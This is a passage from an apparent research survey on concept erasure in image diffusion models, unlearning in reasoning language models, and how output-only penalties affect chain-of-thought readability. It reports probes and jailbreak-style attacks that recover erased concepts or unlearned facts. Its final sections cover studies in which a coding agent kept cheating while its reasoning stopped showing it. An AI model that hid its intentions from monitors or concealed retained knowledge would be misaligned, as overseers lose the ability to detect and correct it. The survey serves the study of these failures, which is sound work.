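A clean experiment would use one model, one concept and one judge. It would train one copy of the model on scores for finished images and another on scores for each denoising step, then start both copies from half-finished images. No published study appears to have done this. Vysotskyi and colleagues compare their critic with plain final-score training and find that the critic learns faster and reaches a higher final reward, but that reward measures aesthetic quality, and both versions optimize the same outcome.

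The nearest thing is an experiment by Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*. They use generative flow networks, which train a model to produce results in proportion to their reward instead of chasing the single best one. Such a network can learn from a condition on each pair of neighboring steps, called detailed balance:

$$F(x_t)\,p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}).$$

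Here $p$ is the probability of a denoising step, $q$ the probability of the noising step that would undo it, and $F$ a learned value for each noisy image. Or it can learn from a single condition on the whole path, called trajectory balance:

$$Z \prod_t p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = R(x_0) \prod_t q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $R(x_0)$ is the reward for the finished image and $Z$ a learned constant. In Kusumba and colleagues' setup, the first version needs a reward estimate for every noisy image along the way, and the second needs only the final one.

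The whole-path version erased nudity better than the step-to-step version. On 1,000 adversarial prompts, nudity appeared 1.7% of the time, against 14.1% for the step-to-step version. Two smaller prompt sets gave the same ranking (2.1% against 8.3%, and 2.5% against 6.4%), though the Last gap is only about three images because that set has 79 prompts. Kusumba and colleagues blame noisy reward estimates at intermediate steps, and they report that the step-to-step version became unstable over time. The experiment therefore compares two training algorithms as much as it compares two places to apply the reward. It still counts against any simple rule that finer supervision erases more. Every test began from pure noise, so none checked whether the models could still produce nudity when started from a partly denoised image.

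Their final method drops the reward model. It records a path that the original model takes under a safe prompt such as "fully dressed", and trains the model to follow the same path when the prompt is "nudity". Kusumba and colleagues prove that if the training loss reached zero, every denoising step under the unwanted prompt would match the original model's step under the safe one. In practice, training consists of 20 iterations on safe paths, so it probably covers half-finished nudes poorly. Even with perfect training, the edited model would still finish a half-drawn nude as a nude if the original model would do so when prompted with "fully dressed".

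### Choosing which steps to train or check

Early denoising steps settle layout and late ones fill in detail, so training them all alike may be a mistake. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) argues that erasing a concept in the early steps distorts coarse structure and can make images collapse, so it concentrates training on intermediate steps. *Set You Straight* (2025) reverses the guidance direction in the middle and late steps and keeps the early ones close to the original. *SPARE* (2026) chooses which steps to train by experiment. It switches the prompt partway through generation and finds the point after which the new prompt no longer changes which concept appears. It then trains only on the interval where the paths to the unwanted concept and its replacement separate.

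Whether training should leave the early steps alone is unsettled. Kusumba and colleagues take half of their training steps from the first 40 of 50 denoising steps, and their edited model had a slightly better FID than the unedited one (17.9 against 18.9). Training on early steps may do much less harm when it pulls the image along a path the original model would take anyway than when it pushes the image away from something.

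The choice of which denoising steps to train on could matter more when someone starts from a half-finished image than it does for ordinary users. Training only the first few steps would be useless, because those steps are already over. Training the middle and late steps at least changes the part that remains. Lu and colleagues' seven methods include neither kind of training, so it isn't known whether late-step methods work better in this case.

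Intermediate steps can also be supervised without any training. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pauses generation, computes the clean image the generator is heading for, and shows it to a vision-language model. If the vision-language model finds the unwanted concept, the remaining steps replace the matching features with those of a harmless concept.

A single check worked best early in denoising, but not at the very start. Without any check, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced nudity on 61.5% of the test prompts. A check at the very start lowered the rate only to 58.0%, because there was nothing to detect yet, while a check after 10 of 50 steps lowered it to 12.0%. With later checks, the rate was 22.0% after 20 steps, 40.0% after 30 and 53.5% after 40. The detector was more accurate by then, but too few steps were left to repair the image. Checking twice, after 10 and 30 steps,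 lowered the rate to 4.0%.

The method only suppresses the concept, because it leaves the weights unchanged and anyone who runs the model without the check gets the original behavior. To lower the rate from 61.5% to 12.0%, the detector must have caught about four in five of the images that would have become nudes after only 10 steps, so the concept is usually detectable by then.

### Starting from another model's half-finished image

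Lu and colleagues tested 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles). The detection rates below come from an image classifier, and according to their appendix, the averages cover the ten objects. The classifier recognized the object in 78.0% of the unedited model's images, so 78% is the practical maximum.

Two of the seven methods, ESD-x and ESD-u, are described above. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary diffusion training on images of the concept, making the model's noise predictions worse. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. UCE and RECE solve directly for new cross-attention weights, and RECE repeats the process to catch text inputs that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them.

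Each figure is the percentage of images in which the classifier found the erased object, except in the last column, which gives its success rate on objects that nobody tried to erase.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized text embedding | Adversarial prompt | Added noise, best of 24 | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
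| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

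Judged by ordinary prompts, all seven methods work about equally well. The probes show larger differences between them. With ten steps of help, ESD-x produced the erased object about 70% as often as a model with no erasure (54.8 versus 78.0), and UCE about 80% as often.

The probes also give different results. Adversarial prompts succeeded against RECE only 7.2% of the time, as expected of a method designed to close off text inputs. But when RECE started from an image already denoised for 5 steps, it completed the erased object 36.5% of the time. STEREO looked almost perfect until the starting image had been denoised for 10 steps. A developer who tested either model only with adversarial prompts would have been much too confident in it.

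The optimized text embedding was the strongest probe for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. This result calls for some caution because the search learns from pictures of the concept and could, in principle, add information from them to the text input. But if that explained most of the effect, the probe should also have worked on gradient ascent, where it stayed at 0.6%.

The rates in the added-noise column are higher than a single run would give, because Lu and colleagues kept the image closest to the concept out of 24 tries. Their results with standard samplers that add some fresh noise at each step are in some ways more worrying, because many users pick such samplers for reasons unrelated to getting around a safety measure. ESD-x almost never produced the concept under the usual deterministic sampler, but produced it about 20% of the time with each of two samplers that add noise. The rates with those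 two samplers were 17% and 18% for UCE, and 13% and 14% for ESD-u.

Kumar and colleagues' outcome-trained model did better on a similar test. They tried nine samplers, some random and some deterministic, and by the end of training the unsafe score was near zero with all of them. Erasure therefore doesn't have to make a model sensitive to the sampler. But the two results involve different concepts and detectors, so they don't show that outcome supervision caused the difference.

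### Does the half-finished image give the concept away?

One objection to the completion test is that the edited model may not need any knowledge of churches to finish one that the original model has already sketched. A general ability to sharpen blurry pictures may be enough, in which case the church in the final image would come from the original model.

This is partly right. Meng and colleagues' detector could usually identify nudity after 10 steps, and the prompt switching in *SPARE* also relies on the concept being fixed after some point. In Lu and colleagues' data, all seven methods did worse with 10 steps of help than with 5, as expected if the starting image contributes something.

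In another of their tests, the context really did give the answer away. They masked a square in the middle of a picture of the erased concept and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier, given the whole picture, then found the concept between 61.7% and 69.1% of the time for every method, including gradient ascent. Because the mask covered only about a fifth of the image, the classifier could recognize the concept from the untouched part, so these percentages are almost no evidence about the edited models.

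In the completion test, the gradient ascent model received the same kind of partly denoised images as the UCE model but finished the object in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for UCE. The task-vector model finished it in 6.1%. So the first 10 steps don't force the concept to appear, and the model must continue generating it during the remaining 40. The difference between UCE and gradient ascent must therefore lie in their weights.

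Most of the drop in gradient ascent's completion rate is specific to the erased concept, though the method also damaged the model more generally. Its success rate on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, about 70% of UCE's 75.0%. If general damage were the whole explanation, we would expect its completion rate to be about 70% of UCE's too, or roughly 43%, but it was only 3.2%.

A harder problem is that gradient ascent may overshoot. It trains the model to make bad predictions on noisy images of the concept, which differs from never having learned the concept. A model that had never seen a church might still use what it had learned about other buildings to turn a half-drawn church into something church-like, and the classifier might accept it. The right control would be a model trained from scratch without the concept, but none of Lu and colleagues' tables includes one. Without it, we can't tell how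 much of the 54.8% for ESD-x comes from what the model retained and how much from the half-drawn image. The 5-step figures are safer to rely on because there is less in the image to copy, and even there ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and RECE all exceed 32%.

### Why step-level training left the concept in place

ESD and gradient ascent both train on single denoising steps but are at opposite ends of the table, so supervising steps is not enough to remove a concept from those steps. One likely reason for the difference is coverage.

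Gradient ascent trains on images of the concept with noise added, so its training states are very close to those the completion test starts from. Lu and colleagues used 500 images per concept, made by the original model. The task-vector method also trains on 500 images of the concept. ESD gets its half-finished images from the model it is editing. Those images show the concept at first but stop doing so as the edit takes hold, so later training rarely includes a half-finished image of the concept. UCE and RECE edit the response to text and don't train on half-finished images.

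The results in the table fit this hypothesis. The two methods that trained on noisy pictures of the concept stayed at or below 6.1% after 10 steps of help, while the other five ranged from 21.2% to 62.1%. STEREO fits less well because it was at 3.2% after 5 steps. The explanation remains a hypothesis because Lu and colleagues didn't vary the training states while holding the rest of a method fixed. The two methods with the best coverage also changed the model in cruder ways than ESD did.

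The same reasoning predicts trouble for outcome supervision, which can succeed just by making half-drawn nudes rare, but the only evidence, from Han and Li, points against this. They tested image-to-image generation, in which the model adds noise to a picture supplied by the user and then denoises it under a new prompt. They supplied 800 nude images with the prompt "a photo of a naked person" and added noise to about the halfway point. Their outcome-trained model returned a safe image 96.4% of the time, compared with 12.4% for ESD and 8.4% for MACE, another widely used step-level method. When the supplied picture was not a nude, ESD and MACE returned safe images 87.2% and 91.0% of the time, so most of their failure came from the starting point.

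This large gap doesn't isolate the effect of scoring the final image. Han and Li's model also had the extra layer that rewrites part of the prompt, and they don't report the image-to-image result without it. Their reward also favored pictures of clothed people, and the test prompt closely resembled the training prompts, so the word "naked" may now cause the model to add clothes, even to a half-finished nude. A test with a neutral prompt, or none, would show whether the model still completes nudes without that word.

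### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations for why an erased concept stops appearing. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the edit changes where prompts lead, so the concept's name no longer produces it. In destruction-based removal, the name still leads to the same region, but images of the concept have become unlikely there, so the model produces the nearest thing it can still draw.

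These two kinds of model can't be distinguished by their ordinary outputs, because both produce a coherent picture of something else. Even a prompt of meaningless letters yields a coherent picture.

The two explanations predict different substitutes. The replacement should consistently be a close neighbor of the lost concept if the name still leads to the old region, but should vary, much as images generated without a prompt do, if the edit has cut the link. Lu and colleagues made 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of erasure and used a network that measures similarity of content to track how far they drifted from the originals. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away and tended to converge on one substitute. With ESD-x and ESD-u, they moved toward varied images that looked unprompted, and stronger editing then made less and less difference. Lu and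 colleagues concede that avoidance can also give consistent substitutes, so this is supporting evidence but can't settle the matter alone.

The probe results mostly fit this division between avoidance and destruction. ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE look like avoidance under every probe that separates the methods, and gradient ascent looks like destruction. Other methods fit neither type. The task-vector model resisted optimized text and half-finished images, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled in a recognizable piece of the painting. STEREO's behavior depended on how many denoising steps the original model had taken. It may be better to treat avoidance and destruction as two ends of a range.

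Outcome supervision doesn't obviously favor erasing a concept over re-routing generation around it. Vysotskyi and colleagues say their method may re-route generation instead of erasing what the network represents, and they saw plausible substitutes appear in place of erased objects. A score on the finished image can't distinguish the two, since both produce an acceptable picture. Even low scores on all these probes wouldn't establish full removal, which also requires that the concept not return after light retraining.

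### The cost to other concepts

The methods that resisted the probes also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognized these concepts in 52.2% of images after gradient ascent, 52.8% after STEREO and 60.4% after task vectors, compared with 70.4% to 75.0% after the four methods that left the removed concept easy to recover. For example, after gradient ascent erased Van Gogh, the model also drew churches and Picassos differently.

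Some loss of this kind is to be expected because concepts share features. As Tu and colleagues erased more celebrities from Stable Diffusion, it became visibly worse at drawing any person, since the features that make up a famous face are largely those of any face. They address this by restricting the weight changes to directions that don't affect the broader category.

It is less clear how steep the trade-off has to be. In the final version of *EraseFlow*, two of the adversarial prompt sets produced nudity in under 1% of images without worsening FID, though a stronger attack still succeeded 33.9% of the time. Han and Li's model could still produce recognizable celebrities in 90.7% of attempts, while its FID rose from 19.6 to 26.7. Neither study tested how its model completes images half-finished by the original model, so they don't show that a method can pass Lu and colleagues' hardest tests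 without a steep trade-off.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which concepts count as unrelated to the erased one. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Edvard Munch's, which is similar. A model that can still imitate Munch keeps much of what it needs to imitate Van Gogh, but losing the ability to imitate Munch counts as damage under the standard measures.

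## When a model unlearns an answer, does its reasoning still reveal it?

A model's reasoning often still reveals an unlearned answer, especially when the unlearning covered only answers. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied a standard unlearning method to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet 19.7% of its reasoning traces still contained relevant information.

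After unlearning, a reasoning model can still reveal leftover information in ordinary use to anyone who sees its reasoning trace. With an image generator, a tester may have to supply a half-finished picture to find a leftover concept.

### Forget loss and retain loss

Most unlearning methods for language models minimize a sum of two losses:

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

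Here $D_f$ is the forget set, the material the model should lose, and $D_r$ is the retain set, a sample of what it should keep. The forget loss $\ell_f$ pushes the model away from its old behavior on the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ preserves its behavior on the retain set, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two losses. Without a retain loss, training could satisfy the objective by ruining the whole model.

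Wang and colleagues started from representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on the network's internal activity:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2\big], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_o}(x)\|^2\big].$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the activity of one intermediate layer as the model reads text $x$, $u$ is a random vector, $c$ is a scaling factor and $\theta_o$ is the original weights. Training pushes the layer's activity toward noise on hazardous text, which leaves later layers little usable information. It keeps the activity as it was on other text.

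RMU doesn't score answers. In unlearning, the choice between outcome and process supervision corresponds to choosing whether the forget loss covers answers, reasoning or both. RMU's forget set contained text about the hazardous subjects but no reasoning traces.

### What RMU left in the reasoning

To measure leakage, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini sort every trace into one of four categories:

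- C1: irrelevant content or unrelated reasoning
- C2: facts or inferences that bear on the question or its answer
- C3: correctly ruling out one or more wrong options
- C4: indicating, supporting or analyzing the correct answer, openly or implicitly

Only traces in C1 count as successes. The other three categories hold 19.7% of traces, down from 72.5% before unlearning, so RMU removed most of the leakage. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 86.5% to 31.2%.

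Some of what remains could be luck. A model that knew nothing and ruled out one of four options at random would be right three times in four, and those traces would be counted in C3. Wang and colleagues don't report a rate for a model that never learned the material, so it's unclear how high the rate would be by chance alone. Still, the answers alone would have made the unlearning look more successful. An accuracy of 30.7% is what a model would score if it knew about 8% of the answers and guessed the rest.

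Wang and colleagues used ZeroThink, which begins the response with an empty reasoning section, to try to stop the model from reasoning. The share of reasoning traces that leaked information fell only from 19.7% to 18.9%, because the empty section did little to stop the model from reasoning about subjects like biology. Penalizing words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce second thoughts, left the rate at 19.6%.

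Unlearning sometimes damaged mathematical ability too. RMU cut the larger model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 93.8% to 72.9%, but the smaller model's score held steady. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of what not to write, reduced the larger model's scores to zero on all three of the study's reasoning tests.

### Extending the forget loss to reasoning

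Wang and colleagues' remedy, R²MU, adds reasoning to both sides of the sum. They cut each hazardous text into $N$ segments, prompt the model to reason about each one, and apply the RMU forget loss to the resulting traces $r_i$:

$$\ell_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|M_\theta(r_i) - c\,u\|^2\Big].$$

Another retain loss, $\ell_{\text{CoT}}$, keeps the model's internal activity unchanged on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The full objective is $\ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two added losses. All figures below are percentages.

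| Model and method | Traces that leak | Hazardous questions answered correctly | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 86.0 |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 86.4 |
| 8B, R²MU without the mathematics examples | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 84.2 |
| 14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 93.8 |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 72.9 |
| 14B, R²MU without the mathematics examples | 0.8 | 31.0 | 26.2 |
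| 14B, R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 91.0 |

Leakage nearly vanished, while answer accuracy, already close to chance, hardly changed. The mathematics examples clearly preserved mathematical ability. They also seem to have protected reasoning about science, since the smaller model's score on hard science questions rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Its general knowledge declined about as much as under plain RMU, with accuracy on the broad MMLU test falling from 53.0% to 46.4%.

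The weak point is the definition of success, because any irrelevant content satisfies C1, even a reasoning trace of pure gibberish. A loss that drives internal activity toward noise might well produce such a trace.

### Answers, reasoning or both

Wang and colleagues changed several things at once. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model and the forget loss fixed and varying only which part of the response the loss covered.

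Yoon and colleagues' benchmark has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and every answer comes with a plausible reasoning trace. They trained a Llama-based DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on the whole benchmark, then had it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. One family of methods used gradient ascent, which makes the chosen text less likely. Another trained the model to say it doesn't know, either by replacing only the answer or by also replacing the reasoning with a trace in which the model tries to recall the fact and gives up.

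The forgetting scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher means less resemblance to the original material. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured scores of 0.10 to 0.16 for answers and at most 0.05 for reasoning even before any unlearning.

| What training changed | Answers, 1% forgotten | Reasoning, 1% forgotten | Answers, 10% forgotten | Reasoning, 10% forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
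| Gradient ascent on answers | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Gradient ascent on reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent on both | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "I don't know" in the answer | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" in reasoning and answer | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Training on answers alone left the reasoning largely intact for all three variants of gradient ascent that Yoon and colleagues tried and all three sizes of forget set. In the clearest case (fourth row, 1% forgotten), the model reached the fact in its reasoning and then answered that it didn't know.

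Feedback spillover from answers to reasoning was evidently weak here. Spillover from reasoning to answers was less consistent. Gradient ascent on the reasoning suppressed answers better than gradient ascent on the answers when 1% was forgotten, but worse when 10% was. Yoon and colleagues' explanation, that disrupting the reasoning keeps the model from reaching the answer, fits only the 1% result.

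*GUARD* suggests that both the answer and the reasoning need supervision. Yan and colleagues rewrote the model's own leaking responses so that the reasoning moves toward uncertainty and ends in a refusal, then trained the model on the rewritten responses. In a preliminary stage of training, supervising only the answer gave a forgetting score of 0.14 for reasoning, and supervising only the reasoning gave 0.36 for answers. The complete method scored 0.84 for answers and 0.62 for reasoning. The paper's table swaps the labels its text gives the two partial versions, but the text's labels fit the scores better.

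*R-TOFU* provides little evidence about whether a model can still reason after unlearning, because training on the benchmark's invented authors had already ruined the model's reasoning. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) tested the model released with the benchmark, before any unlearning, and found that it solved none of the problems in a standard set of grade-school mathematics. The DeepSeek model it came from solved 61.6%.

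### Replacing the reasoning

Li, Chen and Ding trained a sounder starting model and took a different approach to unlearning. In their method, CiPO, the model generates a false answer to each question in the forget set, then generates reasoning that leads to it. Training makes this false response more likely than the model's current response. CiPO collects fresh responses in every round, so if the model starts leaking the fact in a new way, the next round trains against it. This directly aims to improve coverage, and forgetting got substantially worse when Li, Chen and Ding used a fixed set of responses instead.

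They also tried it on 260 questions about real public figures, half of them to be forgotten. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 31.8% on the forgotten half and rose slightly, from 79.1% to 81.5%, on the other half. An AI judge's score for leakage in the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44, and from 0.87 to 0.48 in a second model, based on Qwen. By these figures, more than half of the measured leakage in the reasoning remained, although the abstract describes the knowledge as completely removed from both reasoning and answers.

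As in *R-TOFU*, training only the answer to be "I don't know" suppressed the answers, but the reasoning still leaked them. It cut the Llama-based model's accuracy on the questions it was meant to forget to 5.4%, while its reasoning still scored 0.64 for leakage. The training also made the model refuse too often, and its accuracy on the questions it was meant to retain fell to 10.4%.

CiPO works by teaching the model to state falsehoods and argue for them. Li, Chen and Ding defend this on privacy grounds, because an attacker could infer from consistent refusals that somebody asked for the information to be deleted. That's a reasonable concern, but when the forget set is about real people, the model replaces the deleted information with confident false claims about them.

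### Intercepting the reasoning

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) supervises individual sentences of the reasoning trace while the model is running, without changing its weights. A small classifier checks each sentence. When it finds one that reveals something from the forget set, the system cuts the trace just before that sentence, inserts a short sequence of learned vectors that steer the model toward a refusal, and lets the model continue.

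On the released *R-TOFU* model, no answer leaked, and the forgetting score for reasoning was at least 0.977. Utility was almost unchanged, and responses to forget-set questions took 5.9% longer. A Qwen-based model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. These tests used questions from the forget set, which also supplied the training data. On newly written questions that approached the same facts indirectly, the answers still didn't leak, and the reasoning score was between 0.92 and 0.99.

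Like the mid-generation check on images, this method only suppresses the information and doesn't remove it from the model. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, the classifier found a leak in the initial reasoning for all 400 questions.

Maccoby and Wang also looked at what the models wrote when they didn't leak, which is more informative than the leak rate. These are their results for the 10% forget set, with a different judge and scoring method from those in *R-TOFU*:

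| Method | Answers that don't leak | Of those, refusals | Of those, made-up facts | Of those, incoherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent on reasoning | 19% | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| "I don't know" in reasoning and answer | 17% | 42% | 39% | 18% |
| R²MU | 100% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| REDaCT | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

R²MU's perfect score came from a model that produced no readable answer. One of its traces consisted of 1,523 "sentences" of punctuation. Such traces would have scored well on *R-TOFU*'s own measure for reasoning, because a trace scores higher when it is unlike the original. On 96.2% of the questions, R²MU's collapsed traces scored better than REDaCT's polite refusals on the two similarity-based parts of that measure.

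The broken starting model may have worsened the collapse, but 91% of R²MU's non-leaking responses also collapsed in the Qwen-based model, which Maccoby and Wang had trained themselves. *GUARD* reports the same problem. Its response quality scores for R²MU, out of 1, were 0.02 or 0.03 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.17 to 0.30 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

In the *CiPO* experiments, by contrast, an R²MU model could still solve 49% to 57% of grade-school problems, compared with 62% before unlearning. But that model had forgotten much less, with scores of about 0.4 to 0.6 for both answers and reasoning. These results suggest that R²MU's strength depends heavily on its settings and the starting model, and that at full strength it works by making the model incoherent on the forgotten subject. R²MU's good mathematics scores are compatible with this, because the retain loss protects mathematics.

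### Can the measurements be trusted?

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, question whether the gap between how often a model gives a fact in its reasoning and how often it gives it in its answers measures hidden memory. They planted facts to test this common inference.

They taught a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model short biographies of 60 invented authors, each containing a distinctive phrase. In the training examples, the reasoning restated the biography before the answer. They then applied NPO to the answers only. Afterward, they gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase and searched its reasoning and its answer for the complete phrase.

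At the strongest setting, the phrase appeared in 60% of answers, down from 100%, and in 83% of reasoning traces. This is the expected gap, and it is 23 percentage points wide. In 12 of the 14 cases behind it, the answer only repeated the words of the question, while the trace contained the full biography.

Next they kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's own reasoning with a brief sentence that did not contain the phrase, such as "Completing a fact about" followed by the author's name. The phrase then appeared in only 37% of answers, a drop as large as the gap. When they left the reasoning empty, it appeared in 20%. So whether the phrase appeared in an answer depended partly on what the model had just written in its reasoning.

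When they repeated the whole procedure with a different random seed, the gap was similar, at 18 points, but this time replacing the reasoning raised the share of answers with the phrase from 68% to between 98% and 100%. The second model had plainly kept the facts but didn't state them under ordinary conditions. Since two models with similar gaps responded in opposite ways, you can't tell from the size of the gap how much a model remembers.

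Unlearning failed completely in a Llama-based model, and the phrase appeared in every answer. But the model often left out the marker that closes its reasoning, and the scoring program then treated the whole response as the answer and the reasoning as empty. This produced a measured gap of −92 points between reasoning and answers. Treating the whole response as reasoning would have made the gap +92.

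The audit casts the most doubt on *R-TOFU*-style experiments, which also plant facts, train on traces that restate them, and use a loss that covers only the answer. When Li, Fan and Zhuang planted facts about the same authors but left the biography out of the training traces, no positive gap appeared. Such a gap may therefore show only that training changed the answer and left a memorized script in the reasoning untouched.

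The audit casts less doubt on Wang and colleagues' 19.7% figure. Their model learned the hazardous material in its original training, not from scripted traces. They also used RMU, which acts on internal activity instead of answers, and an AI judge that assessed meaning, whereas the audit matched exact strings. Li, Fan and Zhuang did not test R²MU or the methods from *R-TOFU*, and their NPO run cut accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions from 72% to 47%.

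The leftover text can still be harmful even if it is a script. The prompt contained only an author's name and six tokens of one phrase. If the model responds with a date of birth and a prize, that information must come from its weights, and a user can read it. The audit does undermine the use of the gap as a measurement. It suggests a check that takes little compute, which is to run the same weights once with their own reasoning and once with a fixed sentence in its place, and see whether the answers change.

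### Forgetting or silence

Yoon and colleagues had already found a case where a model withheld answers it had not forgotten. They trained it to say "I don't know" in both its reasoning and its answer. By the fourth pass through the training data, the model seemed to have forgotten completely in ordinary use. But when they forced it to leave its reasoning section empty, or to write there only that it could answer without much thought, its answers again overlapped heavily with the ones it was supposed to have forgotten. Wang and colleagues had tried the same empty reasoning section to prevent leaks, but in this experiment it revealed what the model had retained.

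A likely reason is that the model had learned to claim ignorance after a certain kind of opening, and the empty section put it in a state that training hadn't included. The second model in the audit behaved similarly.

Changing the question, like changing the reasoning, can reveal an unlearned answer. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model unlearn Elon Musk, then gave it multiple-choice questions that didn't name him. Each question described him by one fact and asked which other fact was true of the same person. On questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, it still got 58% to 69% right, and it wrote his name in its reasoning about 90% of the time.

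For obscure people, the name never appeared in the reasoning, yet accuracy stayed between 60% and 90%. A monitor that searched traces for the forgotten name would have found nothing, even though the model could still connect facts about the person. Maharjan and Liu think the model's memory of such people is too weak for it to produce the name, so the name's absence may have little to do with unlearning. Their measure also checks only for the name, and a trace can reveal a lot without including it.

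In a separate test, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that the Qwen model had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, so writing the name helped the model, but it could usually answer correctly without doing so. Reinforcement learning that penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning can likewise teach it to leave information out and still reach the answer.

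*GUARD* held up better when the questions changed. Yan and colleagues paraphrased the questions, added jailbreak-style pressure and tried to extract the facts over three conversational turns. The forgetting score for answers fell only from 0.84 to 0.78 at worst, and the score for reasoning from 0.62 to 0.58, although the responses became less coherent. Those attacks all work through the prompt, so they would not show whether knowledge remains in the model's hidden states or whether light retraining brings it back. Wang and colleagues list retraining among what they did not test for R²MU.

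## What happens to the reasoning when only the output is penalized?

When training penalizes a model for revealing an unwanted behavior in its output, its reasoning tends to reveal less of that behavior too, even if no judge reads the reasoning and the model continues the behavior. Experiments on small models have repeatedly found this effect. It undercuts the common safety measure of judging only the output to keep the reasoning readable.

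### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

Developers adopted this measure because penalizing the reasoning itself during training can teach a model to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that this happened with a coding agent, which kept cheating. They suggested that it may be safer to leave the chain of thought unrestricted and use it only for monitoring. A separate model could summarize the reasoning for users.

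OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. It kept the policy after finding that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs, according to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026).

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect reasoning to be informative when it isn't penalized. One is that training teaches the model to treat its chain of thought as "a private space where it can think whatever it wants". The other is that training favors whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a high-scoring answer, so the chain of thought should contain thinking that matters for the answer.

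The second reason can also support the opposite conclusion. If the score includes a penalty for outputs that look bad, the most useful reasoning is whatever leads to outputs that look good, and that reasoning may leave things out. Baker and colleagues had also noticed that the pressure on outputs to follow usage policies could carry over to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

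Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, traced feedback spillover to two parts of the training update. Call the prompt $x$, the reasoning $z$ and the output $y$. The policy gradient then splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the output, both multiplied by the final score:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})\,\big(g_{\text{CoT}} + g_{\text{out}}\big)\Big],$$

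where $g_{\text{CoT}} = \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)$ and $g_{\text{out}} = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$. The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is for a correct answer, and the penalty $r_{\text{pen}}$ is zero or negative. Both depend only on the output. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and the penalty appears in two of them.

The term $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_{\text{out}}$ changes what the model writes after a given piece of reasoning, as the developer intended. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its outputs may start avoiding it in its reasoning too. Drori and colleagues call this parametric feedback spillover.

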